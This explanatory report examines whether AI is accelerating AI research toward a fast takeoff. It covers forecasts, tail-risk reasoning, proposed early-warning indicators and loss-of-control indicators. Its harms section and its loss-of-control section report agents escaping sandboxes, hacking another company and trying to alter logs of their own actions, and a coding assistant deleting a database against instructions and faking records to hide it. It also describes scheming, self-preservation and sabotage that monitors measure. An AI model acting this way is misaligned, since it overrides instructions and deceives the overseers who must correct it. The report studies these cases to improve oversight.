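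The result still surprised some well-informed people. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and described a higher value as plausible.

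Anthropic's safety policy treats AI-driven progress at twice the earlier pace as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

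### Why a doubled pace is not yet a tipping point

Progress can double in speed while the loop is still well below the point where acceleration sustains itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, a loop of constant strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s). The same formula applies to a nuclear pile just short of its threshold. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3, which correspond to strengths of about 0.2 and 0.7. The generous estimate of 9% per ECI point gives 0.6, so two different methods roughly agree.

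The agreement offers limited reassurance because the formula describes a pace that has settled. If the loop had recently become strong enough to sustain itself, the pace of progress would also double before rising further, and a single measurement could not distinguish a settled pace from a continuing acceleration. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

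The acceleration can continue from a strength of 0.5 only if the loop gets stronger, mainly through AI taking over more of the research. Anthropic's jump from 1% to 26% in five months suggests this is happening quickly, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the easiest work to hand over usually goes first, so the remaining three quarters may take longer than the trend suggests.

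## Why is fast takeoff treated as a tail risk, and is that the right way to see it?

A doubling in the pace of progress at one company could be followed by a fast takeoff next year or by none at all. Governments deciding how much to prepare therefore face a tail risk, an outcome that would do extreme harm but is judged unlikely or has an unknown probability. The term comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve, which represent rare outcomes.

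Every probability given for a fast takeoff is a judgment, because there are no past cases to count. For large earthquakes, which are also tail risks, seismologists can base their estimates on past ones.

A fast takeoff may also leave little chance to learn by trial and error. Normally, investigators study an air crash, manufacturers change the design, and the next aircraft is safer. To show how acceleration could prevent this kind of learning, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course. The scenario speeds everything up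 tenfold, whereas a fast takeoff might speed up AI research even more but leave much of the world at its old pace.

Models of the feedback loop are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge "vast uncertainty" in their data and their model, and plausible values of r lie on both sides of the threshold. Such uncertainty can raise a low estimate a great deal. If a model implies a 1% chance of a fast takeoff, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 30%, the overall chance is about 4%.

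0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

The overall probability is almost four times what the model implies. If the model implied 60% and the alternative were 5%, the same doubt would lower the estimate only to 54.5%. A faulty model is therefore most serious for people who are confident that the risk is tiny.

### What probabilities have people given?

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated how likely effective computing was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective computing combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

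A much larger survey of AI researchers ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, about 300 people answered each of its questions about an intelligence explosion. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" already existed, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Individual forecasts are often bolder. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, based his forecast in *Automating AI Research* (2026) on public evidence about AI's research abilities, and he calls his conclusion reluctant.

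| Source | Event | Probability | How it differs from a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Effective computing grows three times as fast for two years, before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Much smaller speed-up, and extra chips count |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | AI is vastly better than people within two years of high-level machine intelligence | 10% | Starts later and allows two years |
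| Same survey | The argument that AI research could make technology advance over ten times faster within five years is broadly correct | About even | Concerns all technology |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 | Over 60% | Automation, with or without acceleration |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | More than three years of AI progress in less than one | About 60% | Assumes full automation |

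None of these figures is the probability of a fast takeoff. The tripling in METR's question would fit a year of progress into four months, and a burst of data-centre construction could produce it without any automated research. A takeoff in 2030 would not count. The medians could also easily have come out differently, since there were only 18 participants and some of their answers to other questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

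The researchers' 10% is closer in meaning, but AI might automate AI research well before it could do every other job. In that case the takeoff could be over by the time high-level machine intelligence existed. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation was about 70 years later than the date they gave for every task, although the two events are nearly the same.

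Clark's forecast would be consistent with AI building its own successors, each only slightly better than the last. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, and that without them it would improve itself more slowly. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his estimate for 2027 as 30%. Multiplying his 60% for 2028 by Davidson and Houlden's 60% gives 36%, which is too high to call a tail risk, but this assumes that the AI Clark describes can fully replace human researchers, as their model requires. A system could meet his description while falling short of that.

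For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The study gives no probabilities, though, and a risk can be important without being likely. Sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. The sample was not random, and people who find the subject worrying may have been more willing to spend an hour discussing it.

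Forecasters' recent record is a reason to raise the lower estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on its panel expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though it solved only five of 15 problems. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The benchmark errors were all underestimates, though they don't prove that the panel is wrong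 about takeoff.

### What harm could it do?

Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of harm. One is that society could fall behind, because AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work with software and might keep pace with each other. In biology, defenders might fall behind, because a designed virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

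Human oversight could also weaken. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to spot a fault and gradually lose the skill to recognise one, so a system could pass its flaws on to its successors. Clark illustrates this with a safety method that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. If nobody corrects the errors, accuracy falls to 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.

Chan and colleagues point to an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. More capable systems might keep running on outside computers where nobody could shut them down, which at the extreme could result in human extinction.

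The third harm is to checks on power. Courts, competitors and foreign governments can restrain a company or a state only while it cannot vastly outthink them. A small group with secret access to the best systems could use them to sway key decision-makers. Once machines ran the main functions of a state, anyone seizing power would also need fewer people to cooperate. Fear of a rival's breakthrough might also lead a government to attack first.

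A fast takeoff could also bring benefits forward by years or decades. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and factories that build things atom by atom, and MacAskill and Moorhouse add much longer healthy lives and material abundance for everyone. If a treatment would save a million lives a year, a five-year delay would mean five million deaths that it could have prevented.

Even if a fast takeoff happened, the harms might not follow. AI could surpass people in a few narrow fields first, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for physical experiments, specialised materials and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research, and rivals might catch up before anyone gained a decisive lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four months. But a fast takeoff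 would weaken that protection, because at twelve times the normal pace, four months would bring four years of normal progress.

Forecasters disagree much more about the consequences than about the acceleration. METR's participants also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The median expert gave every event a chance of more than 18%, while the median superforecaster gave less than 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match people in all areas, whereas the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

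### When does preparation pay?

The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance of a fast takeoff that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $500 billion. If $50 billion of preparation would reduce the damage by a fifth, it would cut the expected loss by $100 billion, twice what the preparation costs.

Expected loss without preparation: 5% × $10 trillion = $500 billion

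Expected saving from preparation: 20% × $500 billion = $100 billion

Net gain: $100 billion − $50 billion = $50 billion

Preparation is worth paying for here, even though there is a 95% chance that the damage never happens. It would break even at a probability of 2.5%. The relevant probability is that of a damaging takeoff, and METR's two groups disagree about it. With the superforecasters' 0.5%, the same programme would cost $50 billion and save only $10 billion. With the experts' 18%, it would save $360 billion. The gain also disappears if preparation prevents only a tenth of the damage.

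The method breaks down when the probabilities are tiny and the harms enormous. Suppose someone values human extinction at $100 quadrillion, ten thousand times the damage above. The break-even probability falls from 2.5% to one in 400,000. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is one in 400,000 or one in 40 million, so the calculation no longer separates good investments from bad ones. It would justify almost any precaution against almost any feared disaster, and would also justify avoiding the precaution in case it caused the disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A 5% estimate may be badly wrong, but it is large enough to argue about with evidence.

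False alarms can reverse the result even at ordinary probabilities. Suppose the plan includes a halt to AI research that would cost $1 trillion, with a 10% chance of calling the halt by mistake if no damaging takeoff is coming.

95% × 10% × $1 trillion = $95 billion

This turns the net gain of $50 billion into a loss of $45 billion. A mistaken halt could also make people slower to believe the next warning. Cheap measures that are useful anyway, such as better computer security or spare capacity to make vaccines, are much easier to justify than drastic ones that a single faulty measurement could trigger.

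### Does "tail risk" understate it?

Many people close to AI development now consider a fast takeoff likely. According to Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), many people working on AI and its safety now believe that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, progress will speed up dramatically, and systems far beyond the most capable people will quickly follow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The introduction to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) also describes belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

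If they are right, calling fast takeoff a tail risk does practical harm, because governments write contingency plans for unlikely events but build expected ones into budgets, laws and staffing. The forecasters' record and METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic both support this objection.

However, superintelligence by 2030 could also come from a few more years of rapid but steady progress, without a months-long takeoff. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes one industry figure who says the singularity has already begun, but adds that people still choose the research goals and check the results.

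Insiders' confidence is hard to weigh as evidence. They have seen the progress first-hand, and one of Field and colleagues' participants said that earlier objections had repeatedly proved false. Other participants said that firm believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that these companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and notes that METR's assessment came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. These incentives don't make the insiders' claims false, but they are a reason to ask for better evidence.

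It also matters whether "tail" refers to the takeoff or to a resulting catastrophe, because someone could think a fast takeoff more likely than not and still consider a catastrophe unlikely. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Forecasts of less extreme harm are much higher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in mid-2026 gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both medians put harm on that scale at more likely than not, and it could happen without a takeoff.

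### Is it too speculative to guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object from the other side. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a separate, superintelligent species. According to a summary of the paper, they advise making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty. They put these ahead of nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Drastic measures against an intelligence explosion might therefore cause one of the harms they were meant to prevent. Chan and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that a government could use its powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

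Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on how slowly people adopt new technology. O'Reilly recounts Narayanan's example of ChatGPT features that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users used each day. He does not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. But slow adoption mainly limits how soon AI changes the economy. It would not stop a takeoff inside a company, where oversight could also weaken.

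In September 2026, after Anthropic published its figures on AI's share of research work, Narayanan warned against treating the delegation of tasks as a sign of an approaching explosion. People can delegate tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and even automating the process may not speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and release software only moderately faster. He expects something similar in research, with people still doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have more similar ideas, so that individual output rises while collective progress slows.

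Such a gap between output and progress is plausible, though METR's estimate is some evidence against it at one company. Companies also have strong reasons to remove any human bottleneck, and a professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected them to try "by all means".

Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck should stay because it keeps people in control, and he regards a fully closed loop as a better target for regulation than computing thresholds. He disagrees with Chan and colleagues about whether an explosion is likely, but they all want policymakers to pay attention to AI development that runs without people. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on an explosion at all. Since ordinary progress could also produce dangerous capabilities, some preparations make sense whichever side is right about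 takeoff.

### Has expert opinion moved?

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Clark, as well as the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit their employers.

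Press coverage made the claim sound firmer than it was. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrote that self-improving models "will" create an intelligence explosion, but also that the paper's authors considered one far from certain. The paper argues that automation could trigger an explosion and that the stakes justify preparing for it.

The paper does show that the subject has become more respectable. A year earlier, a doctoral student told Field and colleagues that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Now prominent professors have made the case in public alongside senior scientists from companies trying to automate AI research.

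The paper does not show that most experts expect an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors chose to take part, Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI for years, and none of the 22 lists Google as an employer. The paper also gives no overall probability, so people who put the chance at 5% and at 60% could both have signed it.

Repeated surveys are a better measure of how opinion has changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how panel members rated AI's importance by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On average, experts gave the top level an 11% chance. The median expert still did not expect AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical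 work until 2050, assuming it would do so this century. The panel answered before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

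## Which measurements would give early warning?

Early warning of a fast takeoff has to come from measurements of AI research itself, since surveys track opinion. An indicator is a quantity that people track because it should change before a fast takeoff or at its onset. Leading indicators change early enough to leave time to act. Lagging indicators confirm an acceleration that has already begun, which still helps if it has further to go.

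Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and warn that many of them lag. Toner and colleagues make a similar point about their own list. Tests of AI's abilities may give early warning, because a company can hand work over to AI only after AI can do it. Information from inside companies is more realistic, but it arrives later.

### Could the loop sustain itself?

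The return to research, r, is growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to growth in research effort. Measuring it while progress still looks ordinary can show how strong the feedback might become. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of research spending. The inputs are people, computing for experiments, and AI labour (the computing that runs AI researchers).

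As an invented example, suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on people, 60% on experiments and 10% on AI labour. In one year it doubles its researchers, triples its computing for experiments and runs 20 times as much AI labour. With growth rates in natural logarithms,

growth of research effort = 0.3 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 1.17

which means effort grew about 3.2-fold. If algorithmic efficiency tripled in the same year, r is ln 3 ÷ 1.17, or about 0.94. An outsider who left out AI labour would get 1.14, on the other side of 1. This omission is hard to avoid, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data at all on what companies spend on AI labour for research.

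The companies also know how much computing each training run used and how many researchers they employ. Little of the computing data has become public since 2024, and published headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Someone who knew only total research spending could calculate the growth in research effort by subtracting input price inflation from the growth in spending, but no existing price index suits AI research, where computing prices fall quickly and salaries do not.

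The calculation also assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate. When progress starts to accelerate, efficiency lags behind the extra effort, so the estimate of r is too low. The estimate is therefore most useful before an acceleration begins.

The share of research spending that goes to AI labour is also an indicator. If a company spends its money well, an input's share of the budget shows how much research effort depends on that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one more point on the ECI has roughly the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. At the upper estimate, if AI labour made up half of research spending, one more point would raise total research effort by about 15%.

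0.5 × 30% = 15%

That is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in their model. At the lower estimate, AI labour would have to take up the whole budget. A share approaching half would be only a rough warning sign, because the estimates of the trade-off come from two older studies that used different tasks and models. The share could also be misleading if AI became much cheaper to run, since a company could then get more work from it for the same money.

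A simpler figure is the share of research spending that goes to all computing. Companies already track this for budgets and taxes, but it rises with bigger training runs as well as with automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend breaking computing down by use. If a company's own use of AI grows faster than its customers' use, automation is a more likely explanation than a growing business. Chan and colleagues rate this breakdown as highly sensitive, because rivals could learn a lot from it, and suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

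### Cheap ways to estimate what is missing

The gain in research effort per ECI point would show most directly whether the loop can sustain itself, but nobody has measured it. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure the benefits of extra capability. For example, a company could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest.

If the new model scored one point higher, the threshold would be a 15% gain, which a short trial could easily miss amid the ordinary variation in research output. If it scored five points higher, the threshold would be slightly more than a doubling. The trial would still have weaknesses. Teams share their results, so the new model would indirectly help the teams without it. The trial would also measure the output of staff, who account for only part of research effort.

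Another unknown is whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. A company could find out by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. One is to use AI labour in place of people. The other is to ask managers how much more progress they would make if their researchers, their computing, or both were doubled.

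Suppose managers consider researchers and computing equally important, and expect progress to double if both double. If they expect about 41% more progress from doubling either one alone, the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. If they expect only 26%, it is about a third, and a shortage of computing would eventually limit progress no matter how many automated researchers there were. If they expect no gain, it is zero, and adding more of one input is useless without more of the other.

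Managers may guess badly, just as staff misjudge their own productivity. But the survey costs almost nothing, and a company could check some of the answers with a small randomised test.

### Has the acceleration begun?

Toner and colleagues suggest measuring the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author, usually the main contributor to a scientific paper. A company could list every change that went into a new model and ask reviewers whether a person or an AI system contributed most to each one. Counting lines of code or hours of agent work reveals little about who is making the discoveries.

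Each change would need to be weighted by how much it improved efficiency. If AI led 60 of 100 changes but the 40 led by people produced 85% of the gain, AI's share would be 60% by a simple count but 15% after weighting. This indicator lags, because by the time AI leads most advances, most of the research is already automated. Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate the figure, since a high one might attract investors and a low one might keep regulators away.

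Managers' trust in AI may change earlier. Toner and colleagues would compare how much computing goes to experiments designed by people and how much goes to those designed by AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would ask staff how they used AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and whether they adopted its recommendations without significant changes.

Another proposed test is to give the same research tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams. As long as mixed teams do better than AI alone, people still add something. If mixed teams lost that advantage on tasks such as choosing which experiment to run, a major human bottleneck might soon disappear. These trials need skilled volunteers, and the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

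Year-on-year growth in algorithmic efficiency at a fixed benchmark score is a more direct sign of speed. It also lags, because the gain appears only after someone trains and tests a better model. Outsiders can estimate it too, but the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training of small models, to tenfold a year for all stages of training. Anyone who switched methods partway through could mistake the difference for a large acceleration.

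Even with a consistent method, the figure can't separate better ideas from better data or larger training runs. If some improvements work best at large scale, buying more chips will look like faster research. A company could reduce this problem by regularly retraining a few reference models of different sizes. It would also need to track the best achievable score, because reaching an old score with less compute doesn't prove that the best systems are improving.

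Ord argues that leading companies should measure generation time, and perhaps have to report it, especially for pre-training (a model's main training) and for post-training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Generation time is how long one round of improvement takes, while doubling time also depends on how much each round improves the AI. A company that makes its AI four times better every six months has the same three-month doubling time as one that makes its AI twice as good every three months, but the second company's generations are half as long. If each of those shorter generations also began to bring a fourfold gain, the second company's doubling time would fall to six weeks. A falling generation time can therefore be an early sign of faster growth, before the doubling time changes.

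One practical rule would be to measure a generation from when staff begin using a model for research to when they begin using a successor that the model helped to build. Only the company has these dates. Public release dates are a poor substitute, since Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview but obviously took longer than that to develop. A company could also make its generations look shorter by counting every minor update, and a delay in opening a data centre could make them look longer.

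Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period, however accurate, can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later. He recommends also watching how the strength of the feedback is changing and how much further the generation time could shrink.

### Is oversight keeping up?

Faster research is more dangerous if people can no longer check it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by giving them better monitoring tools.

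The most direct way to measure the gap is to count the defects that reviewers missed. A company would take a random sample of the code, data analyses and training-run logs that AI produced. For each item, it would record the review it received, any defects found, how serious they were, and whether people found them during review, after review, or only once the work was in use.

Suppose AI makes 1,000 changes a month, 50 of them faulty, and reviewers catch 90% of the faults. Five faults get through. If AI later makes 10,000 changes a month with the same error rate and equally good review, 50 get through. The company should therefore report the number of missed faults as well as the percentages, which are the same in both cases. Some faults take months to surface, so this number lags and makes the most recent work look safer than it is. Tests designed to catch human mistakes may also miss the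 kinds AI makes, while a company that searches harder will find more faults and look worse.

Researchers' time is easier to track. Software could record how they divide their day among doing research, directing AI systems and checking AI output. More hours of review could mean that automation is spreading. Fewer minutes of review per piece of AI work, combined with more defects found late, would suggest that people are losing control of the process. The records would raise privacy concerns and would not measure how carefully anyone read.

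Companies can also count subversion incidents, in which an AI system sabotages an experiment, hides its misbehaviour or manipulates test results. The count will be too low if some attempts go undetected. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a test that can help to correct it. The company tells an AI system to sabotage work in a sealed copy of the research environment, and measures how often its monitors catch the sabotage. If the monitors catch 40% of these attempts, eight incidents detected in real work would suggest about 20 attempts in total. This estimate is rough because a system that misbehaves unprompted may act differently from one following instructions.

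Permission lists, which set out what AI systems may do without human approval, can change before any of this harm occurs. For instance, letting AI start large training runs by itself would immediately increase the need for oversight. But the written rules may be stricter than daily practice.

Staff surveys could also compare how much AI raises each team's output. If AI triples the output of the people who train models but raises the output of safety researchers by only 50%, safety work will fall behind.

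### What can outsiders see?

Benchmark scores are the easiest leading indicator to obtain. Toner and colleagues arrange the abilities needed for AI research on a ladder, from engineering and running experiments up to proposing ideas and setting research strategy. The time AI takes to climb from one rung to the next gives some idea of when it might reach the top. But in January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, where humans are likely to remain a bottleneck longest.

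The shape of a benchmark curve can also be misleading, because it depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. The rating scale is logarithmic, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A change of slope on the same scale is more informative than whether the curve looks straight or steep.

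Job advertisements and professional networking sites show some of a company's hiring. A company that laid off junior engineers while recruiting research scientists might expect to automate engineering soon. But people can become more valuable shortly before full automation, because progress then depends on the few tasks that AI still cannot do. A company might therefore keep hiring until very late, and layoffs could begin only after AI had taken over the work.

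The gap between internal and public models includes both how long a company uses a model before releasing it and how much better that model is than anything the public can use. If the delay grew from weeks, as with Mythos Preview, to many months, the reason might be that the model is worth more to the company for doing research than as a product. The company could also be testing the model's safety or waiting for enough chips to serve customers. Outsiders usually learn how long the delay is only when it ends, and until then public benchmarks understate what AI can do.

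Chip rental prices are a more speculative sign. The price of renting a particular chip would normally fall as newer ones arrived. If it rose for months while supply kept growing, someone would have found a more valuable use for computing. That use might equally be automated research or a popular consumer product. Automated research would be the more likely explanation if AI companies' revenue was not also rising. But companies that own their chips could expand their research without affecting rental prices.

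In the table, "illustrative" means that the reading is an invented starting point, with no evidence for that exact value.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | Leads or lags | Reading that would cause concern | Origin of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Companies, if they run trials | Leads | 15% or more | Cunningham and colleagues |
| AI labour's share of research spending | Companies | Leads | Approaching half | Calculated from figures in Cunningham and colleagues |
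| Return to research (r) | Companies; outsiders have rough estimates | Leads | Above 1 after correcting for growth in chips | The growth equation |
| Generation time | Companies | Leads | Halves from one pre-trained model to the next | Illustrative |
| Share of advances led by AI | Companies | Lags | More than half, weighted by gain | Illustrative |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Companies; outsiders have rough estimates | Lags | Rises from threefold to ninefold a year with no faster growth in training compute | Illustrative |
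| Defects found late | Companies | Lags | More defects while AI's role in high-stakes decisions grows | Chan, Padarath and colleagues |
| Subversion incidents | Companies | Lags | More frequent or more severe, even if monitors stop them | Chan, Padarath and colleagues |
| Benchmark slope | Public | Leads | Two companies in a row exceed the 90% range of the ECI trend | Illustrative |
| Hiring | Partly public | Lags | Junior engineers leave while research scientists join | Toner and colleagues |
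| Gap between internal and public models | Companies, until release | Lags | Grows from weeks to six months | Illustrative |
| Chip rental prices | Public | Unclear | Rise for six months while supply grows | Illustrative |

AI companies hold almost all the data on the indicators that change early and are most directly tied to the feedback loop. Outsiders can see benchmarks and prices, but these are the least connected to what happens inside a laboratory.

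### Acceleration and loss of control

A separate set of indicators concerns how AI systems behave. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. They list seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system:

- **Scheming:** the system covertly pursues goals of its own while appearing to cooperate.
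- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people, or coordinates with other AI systems to get round human control.
- **Deception:** it creates false beliefs by lying or by leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or data beyond what people have allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, an AI system learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and kept running to the right.
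- **Model and behaviour drift:** it gradually loses its safe behaviour during use, which could eventually include changing its own design or training.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish these indicators from "indications", or documented cases, and report indications of all seven. In 2025, for example, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the loss.

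That incident was a failure of control and had no bearing on the speed of AI research. Research could also accelerate dramatically with AI systems that did exactly what people asked, and someone who watched only for misbehaviour would miss it. Tracking only the pace of progress could miss a dangerous system that arrived when expected. Subversion incidents belong on both lists, because an AI system that sabotages research could pass its faults on to its successors.

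Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also use different warning levels, which run from 0, when nobody has observed any of the seven behaviours, to 5, when controls have failed and corrections no longer work. At level 1 the behaviours appear only in research settings. They appear in real use as isolated incidents at level 2 and as consistent patterns at level 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment and cases that combine three or more indicators.

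The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, as incidents at level 1 do, but the agents' coordination and attempted cover-up resemble level 4. Automated AI research would make such cases more common, because a company that runs its research with AI agents is using them for real work inside its own laboratory.

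## How could the warning fail or come too late?

Good indicators would not guarantee a useful warning. People would still have to agree on what the numbers meant, and do so before the fastest part of the takeoff.

### One record, several shapes

As with chess ratings, the apparent shape of AI progress depends partly on the scale. Suppose an AI system's success rate on a kind of task rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%. The gains shrink from five percentage points to two and a half, but the average number of tasks per failure grows exponentially, from 10 to 20 to 40.

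The two main capability scores differ in a similar way. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the ECI and found that the best models' scores rose roughly linearly. When they converted the scores into METR's time horizons, the same progress became exponential growth of about 7.6-fold a year.

A sudden doubling in speed would put a kink in both graphs on the same date. A strengthening feedback loop would probably produce a gradual acceleration instead, which is harder to establish because a scale that compresses high values can turn an upward curve into a straight line.

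Ord shows that if a measure goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. This is little help to a regulator, who needs an answer long before that date. For some other pairs of measures, one can also go to infinity without the other. A time horizon could become infinite because an AI system had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task METR tests, even if it still could not learn on the job.

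### Evidence that fits both sides

Even with an agreed scale, past measurements would not settle whether progress will keep accelerating. Two companies could each make their software 16 times as efficient in a year, with each doubling quicker than the last. One might still have plenty of good ideas and keep accelerating, while the other runs out of ideas the following month. Their records up to that point would be identical, which is why Ord warns about measurements over a limited period.

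The problem is worst near the threshold, where a small measurement error can reverse the forecast. Tadepalli's simulations are in this region, since they split almost evenly between explosion and no explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, so better data on efficiency would narrow the forecast considerably, although they could not show when the ideas will run out.

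People also interpret the same evidence differently. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants who expected an explosion and those who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary results. For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting rapid progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. Similarly, when AI automates more research tasks, one side sees a growing workforce and the other sees the easy tasks running out.

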